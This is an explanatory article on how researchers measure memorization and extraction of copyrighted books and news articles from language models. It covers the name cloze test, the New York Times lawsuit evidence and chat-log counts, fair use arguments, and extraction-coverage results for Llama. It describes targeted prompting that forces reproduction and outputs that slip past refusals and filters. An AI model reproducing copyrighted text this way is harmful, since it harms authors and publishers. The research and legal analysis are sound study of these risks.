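# Extracting copyrighted books and news articles from language models, and the lawsuits that use the results

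## What memorization is, and how "Speak, Memory" tested which books GPT-4 knew

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. Those collections include copyrighted books and news articles, and a model will sometimes output long passages of them almost word for word. Researchers measure this by prompting models and comparing the output with the originals. Authors and publishers suing AI companies in the United States use similar results as evidence, and the companies dispute what those results prove.

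Much of the dispute comes from treating different results as the same. A model may be able to name a novel's hero without being able to reproduce a page of the book, or to reproduce one page but not the next.

### How a model comes to memorize text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, at each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far and repeats.

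Most passages leave only a faint trace in the weights, but for some, the adjustments add up until the model gives a very high probability to each token of the passage in turn. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright for a legal audience, Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has **memorized** a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. **Extraction** means that a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets one. **Regurgitation**, in the narrow sense, means that the model outputs such a copy when the user was not trying to obtain it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the word more broadly, as litigants often do, for any output of such a copy, whatever the user intended, which makes extraction one kind of regurgitation.

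A text can therefore be in the training data without the model having memorized it, and a model can have memorized a text that no known prompt extracts. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the second situation, imperfectly, to Google Books, which holds scans of entire books but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds some snippets and pages. Successful extraction shows that the model memorized the passage, but a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work.

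What a model memorizes depends mostly on its size and how often text is repeated in its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the Pile, a public training collection, by giving them all but the last 50 tokens of sequences from it. An attempt succeeded if the model produced those last 50 tokens exactly. The success rate rose steadily with the number of times a sequence appeared in the training data, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The rate also rose with prompt length, with the largest model completing 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. The researchers deliberately sampled heavily repeated text, so these percentages show trends, not overall rates. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

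That study examined existing models, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own for *Hubble*. They inserted chosen passages into the training data between 0 and 256 times, assigning the number at random so that they could attribute differences in memorization to repetition. Their model with 8 billion weights memorized passages after fewer repetitions than their model with 1 billion. The same number of repetitions had a weaker effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed any memory of them.

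### Why researchers ask for fifty matching tokens

A short match between a model's output and a book may be coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's minimum for a valid claim of extraction as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words of English. A longer match is less likely to be coincidence because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an example from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), each token has a 90% chance, and a particular run of 50 comes out about 0.5% of the time. At the same odds, a run of five tokens would come out 59% of the time. Ordinary prose is seldom predictable enough for a model to get 50 tokens in a row right without having memorized them.

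Even a long match between a model's output and a book is not evidence of memorization if the prompt contains the matching text. Cooper gives the example of a user who includes the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a request and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot copies the sentence from the request, so its weights need not contain it.

Even a 50-token match may not show memorization when the text is formulaic. Carlini and colleagues gave their Pile sequences to GPT-2, an older model with a different training set, and it still completed about 6% of them exactly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The GPT-2 run is a **negative control**, which repeats the test on text the model has not been trained on to show how often the method gives a false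 positive.

A match of 50 tokens is good evidence that a model has memorized text, but it doesn't settle whether copyright was infringed. The 50-token threshold is scientific, and courts have no equivalent. Cooper and Grimmelmann point to one ruling that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, and to another that denied protection to a longer advertising line for a deodorant.

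### The copyright questions

Cooper and colleagues sort the pending American lawsuits by three questions:

- Does a company infringe when it copies protected works in order to train a model?
- Is the trained model itself a copy of works it has memorized, in the sense that copyright law gives to "copy"?
- Does the model's output infringe when it reproduces protected text?

A company that has copied a work without permission can still win by showing fair use. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to consider. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work, and a novel generally gets stronger protection than a factual report. The third is how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was to the whole. The fourth is how the use affects the work's value or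 potential market.

Memorization is most relevant to whether the model itself is a copy and whether its outputs infringe copyright. It is less relevant to the copying done for training, because a company that copies a book to train a model has copied it even if the model retains none of it. Cooper also warns against inferring market harm from an extraction result. Extracting text doesn't establish that the output could replace the original for a paying reader, which depends partly on how complete the output is.

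### The name cloze

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the models' training data at the time. The researchers work in cultural analytics, the computational study of literature and culture. They worried less about copyright than about scholars testing a model on novels it had memorized and then overestimating how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

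"Speak, Memory" tested GPT-4 with a fill-in-the-blank exercise called a **name cloze**. The researchers used software to tag the names in each book, then kept passages of 40 to 60 tokens, made up of whole sentences, in which the software had found exactly one name, that of a character. They dropped any book with fewer than 100 such passages, drew 100 at random from each of the others, and replaced the name in each passage with a mask. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training, showed it two solved examples, and asked for a one-word name even if the answer was uncertain. A book's score is the share of its 100 passages for which the model gave the right name.

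In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, heavy rains have softened the land, and "[MASK] and his family went to the farm" with seed-yams, hoes and machetes to start planting. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". Human accuracy on a sample of 100 passages was 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have been right 0.6% of the time.

The set covered 571 works of English-language fiction. It comprised 91 novels published before 1923, 90 Pulitzer Prize nominees, 95 bestsellers, 101 novels by Black authors, 95 works from English-speaking countries outside the United States and Britain, and 99 works of genre fiction. The scores are now history, because OpenAI has replaced both models. GPT-4 averaged 6.81% and ChatGPT 2.51%, according to Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, who later reused the data. The averages conceal a very uneven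 distribution:

| Group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
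| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored highest, at 98% for GPT-4 and 82% for ChatGPT. Among books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* led with 76% for GPT-4, followed by *1984* at 57%, *The Fellowship of the Ring* at 51%, *Fifty Shades of Grey* at 49% and *The Hunger Games* at 48%. Scores then dropped quickly, to 7% for the fiftieth-ranked copyrighted book.

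For comparison, Chang and colleagues ran the passages through BERT, an older Google model that predicts masked words. It scored close to zero on nearly every book but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's developers had named its training sources, including BookCorpus, which supposedly held free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues searched a public copy of BookCorpus and found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, along with Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*. This is the most persuasive check in the study because the researchers could compare an unusual score with the actual training data, which they didn't have for GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

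To explain GPT-4's high scores, "Speak, Memory" measured how often text from each book appears on the web. It took ten strings of ten words from each book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two large training collections, C4 and the Pile. The rank correlation between these counts and GPT-4's scores, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.70 and 0.84 for books published before 1928 and between 0.21 and 0.41 for later books. Strings from the first *Harry Potter* book returned 3,074 Google results on average, and strings from *A Game of Thrones* returned 41. Many of the pages with copyrighted text were something other than pirated copies of whole books, such as reader reviews on Goodreads and study notes on sites like Course Hero and LitCharts.

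Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular public-domain books into training data equally often, and their models memorized the two kinds almost equally well. Popular books may therefore score higher mainly because more of their text is in circulation.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether memorization distorts other results, which was their original concern. They asked the models to date a novel from a 250-word passage. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for the lowest tenth. ChatGPT's errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years. The researchers concede that a model may simply recognize a book such as *Pride and Prejudice* and recall its date. Recalling the date does not help with a second task, estimating how much time passes within a scene. On that task, the gap between the two groups was not statistically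 significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths instead.

### What a recalled name proves

A high name cloze score is not extraction as Cooper defines it, because the model fills in only one name rather than reproducing 50 tokens. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) tested reproduction directly by asking ChatGPT for the full text of 240 poems and comparing its output with the originals. ChatGPT returned 72 of the poems in recognizable form, allowing for differences of up to 30% of a poem's length.

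Zhang and colleagues found that a model can fill the blank in a name cloze without remembering the passage, which weakens the test as indirect evidence of memorization. The tagging software missed some names, including "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort", and left them in the passages. Words such as "Muggles" and the dialect of the gamekeeper Hagrid identify a book just as clearly. A model that recognizes the novel can then guess its hero, and the main character was the right answer in 29.48% of the English passages. For example, a mention of yams can suggest *Things Fall Apart*, whose hero is Okonkwo. The human baseline shows only that people who do not recognize a passage cannot complete it, so it does not rule out this strategy.

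ChatGPT's mistakes on *The Silmarillion* fit the same suspicion. "Melkor" was the correct answer for eight passages, but ChatGPT never gave it. Four times it wrongly answered "Aragorn", the better-known hero of another Tolkien book. The size of the effect must depend on how much one character dominates a book, so the 98% for *Alice* is less impressive than it looks.

More evidence comes from Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, who ran a version of the test on newer models with 20 books and a more even spread of names. GPT-4o filled in 38.6% of the English blanks and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, 33.1%. On books published in 2024 accuracy was close to zero. That is the negative control that Chang and colleagues lacked, and it makes it hard to argue that the models were merely good at guessing names from context. (The scores are not comparable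 with those of 2023, since the books and the rules for choosing passages differ.)

Srivastava and colleagues also had the English passages machine-translated into six languages in which no translation of the books existed, including Sesotho and Tahitian. GPT-4o still supplied the right name in 6.3% of cases. It could not have memorized the translated wording, so some correct answers must draw on knowledge of the book that carries over from one language to another. Identifying the book from passages that kept their names was evidently much easier than supplying a missing name. GPT-4o succeeded with 69.4% of the new translations and 92.3% of the English originals.

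Zhang and colleagues had first repeated the original experiment on models whose weights anyone can download, using the same English passages and adding 575 French books. As in the original experiment, almost every model scored highest on *Alice*, scores were higher for older books than for copyrighted ones, and science fiction and fantasy stood out. But the scores were tiny. In English, three models from the French company Mistral scored just under 1% and the rest scored between 0.01% and 0.27%. In French, the best performer was CamemBERT, a specialized relative of BERT. Training one Mistral model further on the task raised its score only from 0.83% to 0.89%, so a misunderstanding of the prompt does not explain the low scores.

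Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model needs the full text of a book to score well. They used four books and 14 saved copies of OLMo, an open model with a public training set, each from a different stage of its training. Scores for the two public-domain novels jumped near the end, around the time the model probably reached the full texts. Scores for the two copyrighted novels did not jump, and OLMo was already getting some names in *The Silmarillion* right at an early stage. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that quotations scattered across the web were enough. Four books are a small sample, and the researchers could not establish exactly which data OLMo had processed at each stage, but the result is consistent with the Goodreads and LitCharts pages found in 2023. They concluded that the name cloze cannot establish whether a developer trained on the full text of a copyrighted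 book. Chang and colleagues had also written that outsiders could not determine whether the books were in OpenAI's training data.

A high score is thus fair evidence that a model has processed a lot of text from or about a book. It does not identify the source of that text, and it gives little indication of how much of the book the model could output. Researchers still use the test for screening. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play by language models, used it as one of five checks that a set of stories was unknown to the models under test. Reviewers examined every flagged case by hand and found no real memory of the text in any of them. Some cases were flagged because of names that are easy to guess.

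The first authors to sue OpenAI relied on weaker evidence than the name cloze. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad argued in 2023 that ChatGPT could summarize their books only because OpenAI had trained it on them, as Fox Business reported in *Authors sue OpenAI for copyright infringement, claim ChatGPT unlawfully 'ingested' their books*. Their complaint also cited a 2018 OpenAI paper that named BookCorpus as training data for an early model. The Authors Guild made a similar argument from accurate summaries, according to the case notes in Knowing Machines' *authors guild v openai*. But ChatGPT could have learned to summarize the books from reviews and study guides. The same objection applies to the name cloze, though a summary is easier to assemble from secondary sources than the name missing from a random passage. No complaint or court opinion is known to cite *Speak, Memory*, but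 with dozens of cases pending, one may exist.

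## New York Times v. OpenAI: the reproduced articles and how often reproduction happens

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a Manhattan federal court on December 27, 2023. Its evidence included long passages of its own articles that GPT-4 had output, which were stronger evidence than an accurate summary would have been. In the complaint, The New York Times (2023) alleged that OpenAI's models hold "memorized" copies of many articles in their parameters (weights), and that those copies are themselves unauthorized. The lawsuit therefore concerns what the models contain as well as what they output.

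### The hundred examples

The New York Times filed Exhibit J with its complaint, a set of one hundred examples, each from a single article. For each example, the newspaper's side split the article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part and placed the output beside the real continuation, with identical wording in red. Researchers call the opening a **prefix** and the true continuation a **suffix**. Carlini and colleagues had used the same procedure on sequences from the Pile.

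In one example, the prompt was the first 21 words of a June 2020 article about American intelligence on Russian bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. The prompt ended mid-sentence. GPT-4 reproduced the next 153 words exactly, left out a single "that", and matched the article again for the last 25 words of its output. The 153-word run is about four times the minimum for a claim of extraction. Another prompt was seven words from the opening of an article about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and GPT-4 continued with more than 70 words copied exactly from the article.

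Other examples needed prompts several paragraphs long and matched less closely. In an article about New York taxi permits, GPT-4 skipped a sentence saying that the city had made $855 million from them. In one about giant hornets, it followed the text for several paragraphs and then described a meeting of scientists, while the article describes a man finding a dead hornet at his home.

Exhibit J lists only successes, so nobody can calculate from it how often such prompts work or how many other articles GPT-4 had memorized.

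### Recalled text and fetched text

ChatGPT can also output a newspaper's words without having memorized them. In early 2023 OpenAI added a web-browsing function, which it calls Browse and the publishers call retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then picks the pages that look relevant, requests their content and writes an answer from what it receives.

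Repeating a sentence from one of those pages may infringe copyright, but it isn't evidence of memorization, just as repeating a sentence from the user's request isn't. For example, a model cannot have memorized a breaking news article published after its training ended, so any passage it reproduces from that article must have come from the web or from the user.

The lawsuit's Exhibit J concerns memorization, since the Times presents each output as coming from GPT-4's memory. The claims about Browse concern retrieval, and most of them do not involve output. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), more than 96% of the copies that the publishers attribute to Browse were search results with a short snippet, which ChatGPT used to decide which pages to open.

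### The "rare bug" defense

OpenAI responded in a blog post on January 8, 2024, calling regurgitation "a rare bug". It also said the Times was "not telling the full story", as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

In February, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024), OpenAI accused the Times of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and said that the results in Exhibit J had taken tens of thousands of attempts. According to OpenAI, the prompts exploited a bug, broke its terms of use, and contained portions of the articles that the Times wanted to elicit. OpenAI also said that virtually all of those articles were already on multiple public websites.

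The Times replied in March that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to elicit memorized stories, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The Times also denied that detecting the copying of its own work was wrongdoing.

Techdirt argued that the prompts had narrowed the possible output until a near copy was almost the only answer left. That doesn't explain the Afghanistan example, because 21 words of news prose don't determine the next 153. GPT-4 must have had the text in its weights. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts still matters, because if most attempts failed, Exhibit J is little evidence of what ordinary readers could obtain. If the articles were on many websites, GPT-4 probably processed them many times in training, which would help explain why it memorized these articles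 and not others.

The number of failed attempts was still in dispute two years later. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

### The fight over the chat logs

The publishers wanted ChatGPT's own records to find out what happens in ordinary use. By then the Times had been joined in court by the publishers of the Daily News and seven other papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the media company Ziff Davis. In a motion for sanctions, the group, which calls itself the News Plaintiffs (2026), gives its account of what followed.

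The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. In July 2025 their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, would contain relevant output. OpenAI (2025) later cited this estimate as the publishers' own admission that at least 99.99% of the records were irrelevant.

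OpenAI then declined to produce the full sample, citing its users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered it in November 2025 to hand over all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider, and Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had delivered the conversations on December 15, but with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

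In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older conversations from before the company installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers say the sample of 20 million conversations is no longer representative. By their account, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, although Wang had ordered it in May 2025 to preserve such data, and replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that these changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. In July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. The court had not decided the motion when the parties filed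 their main briefs in September.

### Twenty-four in 20 million

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%, or about 1 conversation in 830,000. The publishers' experts calculated rates between 0.000002% for The Intercept and 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group.

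Even a very low rate can produce many verbatim reproductions. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, the same rate would mean about 1,200 verbatim reproductions a day, or some 440,000 a year. With one conversation a week, it would be about 62,000 a year. These totals are only illustrations, because they assume a number of conversations and apply a rate from older models to current ones.

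The rate is uncertain even for the period it covers. If the sample were truly random, the 95% range for a count of 24 would be about 15 to 36, or 770 to 1,800 cases per billion conversations. The replacements add an error of unknown size, and so do the conversations that users deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode, because many of those no longer exist.

The count covers only these publishers' articles, so the rate for all copyrighted text must be higher. It also misses close paraphrase, because the experts searched for verbatim text. But some of the matches were short. OpenAI says the longest was 29 words in one analysis and 43 in another, and a 29-word match would fall below the researchers' minimum for extraction. Some matches may also have come from web pages rather than the model's weights, because the sample includes conversations in which ChatGPT used Browse.

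The 24 cases are those that got past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI describes these safeguards in its companion *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the related lawsuit that book authors brought. The company removes duplicate passages from its training data, which reduces memorization. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output against a list of passages that its tests found the models likely to reproduce. Refusals and filters stop memorized text from reaching the user but leave it largely intact in the model's weights.

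PPC Land reports that the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, which appears to be the 20 million plus the 88 million from before the filter. That is 1 in 1.6 million, about half the rate in the smaller sample. If the filter were the main reason for the low count, adding the older conversations should have raised the rate. The comparison is rough because the experts used different methods and because, according to the publishers, the older data contain no Browse conversations, in which ChatGPT could have copied from a web page.

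### Why targeted prompts give a different answer

Both sides also ran experiments in which they tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI summarizes them as follows, next to the count from ordinary conversations:

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations (OpenAI's expert) | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| Prompts about 710 random articles (OpenAI's expert) | More than 68,000 outputs | None |
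| Prompts meant to force reproduction of 19 articles (OpenAI's expert) | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Prompts meant to force reproduction (publishers' experts) | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

OpenAI stresses that the publishers' experts used models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot use. It also compares the experts' 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts in the Google Books case recovered from that service, which an appeals court held to be fair use in 2015. But a small percentage can still mean many articles. The Times alone claims 6,030,928 articles, and 2.5% of them would be about 150,000. Some articles could also come out nearly whole even if the average is low.

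The count from ordinary conversations measures how often users receive reproduced text. It depends on what people ask, and most people do not ask for old newspaper articles, so the count could be close to zero even if the model had memorized an entire archive. Targeted prompts measure how much text can be extracted from the model, which gives a minimum for how much it has memorized.

The two measurements differ widely in the authors' lawsuit. In the same 20 million conversations, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from the authors' 212 books, the longest being 122 words. The authors' expert, after more than 5.3 million prompts, obtained 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but it is more than fifteen times as long as the longest passage in the ordinary conversations.

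How often ordinary users receive reproduced articles is most relevant to the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market. Results from targeted prompts are more relevant to whether the model contains a copy. Even a very low rate among ordinary users would not settle whether a particular output infringes, and OpenAI accepts that such an output would need its own analysis.

### The fair use arguments

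OpenAI argues that it trained its models to learn patterns of language and facts about the world, which is a different purpose from informing readers. It says that nobody owns facts and that news articles consist largely of them. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, so the company doubts that ChatGPT competes with them. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' websites. OpenAI also says that the publishers gave implied permission for Browse by leaving it unblocked for months, when they could have blocked it with a short entry in robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid.

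Most of the publishers' case does not depend on how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. According to PPC Land, the publishers ask the court in their September brief to hold the companies liable for copying at several stages, starting with collecting the articles and training models on them. For now, they are arguing their claims about output and retrieval only against Microsoft, because they want the court to decide on sanctions before they argue those claims against OpenAI. They also point to a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI obtained under a license for noncommercial use.

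In their reply of October 23, 2026 (docket number 2118), the publishers argue that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes the 76-page filing. The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles, even though the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to learn general patterns. They deny giving implied permission, since copyright does not require owners to opt out, and note that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing.

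The publishers say the companies bear the burden of proof on market harm. Their September evidence includes Microsoft records showing that users click through to news sites less often from its chatbot Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are redacted in the public version. They also calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. If the court accepts this kind of competition as harm, it could rule for the publishers even if ChatGPT never reproduced a sentence of their articles.

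OpenAI filed its own reply the same day (docket number 2207). According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company repeats the count of 24 and accuses the publishers of confusing training with Browse. It denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier model, on the licensed collection. It relies on two California rulings in favor of AI developers, Bartz and Kadrey, and argues that a third case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross, is different.

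The US government sides with the defendants on training. In its brief, the US Department of Justice (2026) links this issue to the national interest in leading the world in AI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler interprets the brief as a request for the court to judge each use separately, so that the ruling on copying for training would not depend on whether outputs reproduce protected text. On that reading, the government's support does not extend to reproduced articles.

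The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief that supports neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Judge Stein had not decided the summary judgment motions when Rijo wrote on November 2, and no decision is known as of early December 2026.

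## Recovering whole books from Llama and from commercial models

The experts in the New York Times lawsuit prompted OpenAI's models and counted the passages they output. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also calculate how likely the model is to output a passage without having to generate it. In the 2026 revision of their study, Cooper and colleagues calculated these probabilities for 14 open-weight models and 200 books. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely.

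### Extraction probability and coverage

For each test, the researchers took 100 consecutive tokens of a book and used the first 50 as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix. The **extraction probability** is the chance that the model, given the prefix, outputs the exact suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, where each probability depends on all the text before that token:

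extraction probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the researchers found that Llama 1 30B, an earlier Meta model, had a 35.2% chance of producing the exact 50-token suffix when given the prefix. A person who kept submitting the prefix would need about three tries on average to get the suffix (1 ÷ 0.352 ≈ 2.8). To reach 35.2%, the 50 tokens must average about 98% each; at 90% each, the chance would be only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

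The researchers found this number by running each passage through the model once and reading off the probability of every token, so they didn't have to submit the prefix repeatedly. The method suits open-weight models because commercial services rarely show outsiders these probabilities.

Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. Because each suffix is 50 tokens long, reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

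To examine a whole book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and repeated the calculation, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders usually don't know how a developer divided the text for training, and the model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away. **Extraction coverage** is the share of the book that lies inside at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 25%, which means the model produces the suffix at least one time in four on average, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *1984* was 54%.

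Even when coverage is high, someone without the book couldn't read it this way, because the prefixes are real text from the book. They would need at least half of it to recover the other half. For a suffix at the 0.1% threshold, they would also have to recognize the one correct output among about 1,000.

### Harry Potter, Sandman Slim and the average

The 200 books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. At higher thresholds, the two books compare as follows:

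| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

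43% of *Harry Potter* lies in suffixes that Llama 3.1 70B generates at least half the time. The tiny figures for *Sandman Slim* may have little to do with the novel itself, because much of what the researchers extracted from barely memorized books consisted of copyright notices, publishers' addresses, page numbers and author biographies, which appear in similar form in other books and on websites.

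Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. This is consistent with the 96% figure for *Harry Potter* because a single book is a tiny part of the collection. If the model had memorized 1,000 books of average length completely and nothing else, it would have memorized about 0.5% of Books3. A company could then truthfully describe memorization as rare in its training data, even though the model had memorized 1,000 whole books. Courts generally assess infringement work by work, so the average is of limited use to them.

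Many books fall between the extremes. *The Alchemist*, one of the books drawn at random, had coverage of 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% in DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% with the usual 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so low coverage with short prefixes is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book. The method also does not count a suffix that differs from the original by a single token. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report significantly more memorized text when near-exact matches are counted as well.

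It is unclear why Llama 3.1 70B memorized so much more than the other models. The most heavily memorized books were very popular ones, which probably appear many times in the training data, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that duplicates are the whole explanation. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Qwen 2.5 72B did better on standard benchmarks and memorized less.

### Two negative controls

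Cooper and colleagues checked their method with two negative controls. In the first, they tested the same books on Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but Phi 4 passed the 0.1% threshold in only four small areas. These contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4's training data very likely included these quotations from other sources, so the text in the four areas is probably memorized too.

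They then tested the same Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The threshold of one in 1,000 is a trillion times higher. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely to explain the *Harry Potter* results, and the threshold probably excludes a lot of memorized text.

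Some researchers, including Morris and colleagues in 2025, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete passages that were not in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that those experiments left near-copies of the test passages in the training data. For example, a model may complete a line of the US Constitution because it was trained on the same line in another document. They accept part of the concern, though, and argue that every claim of extraction needs a matched comparison with text from outside the training data.

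### Regenerating a whole book

The sliding window recovers a book only in pieces. Cooper and colleagues then tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce one from start to finish. They gave it the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it write 50 tokens at a time, always continuing from its own earlier output. Their software looked for the most probable continuation at each step, so the result did not depend on random sampling.

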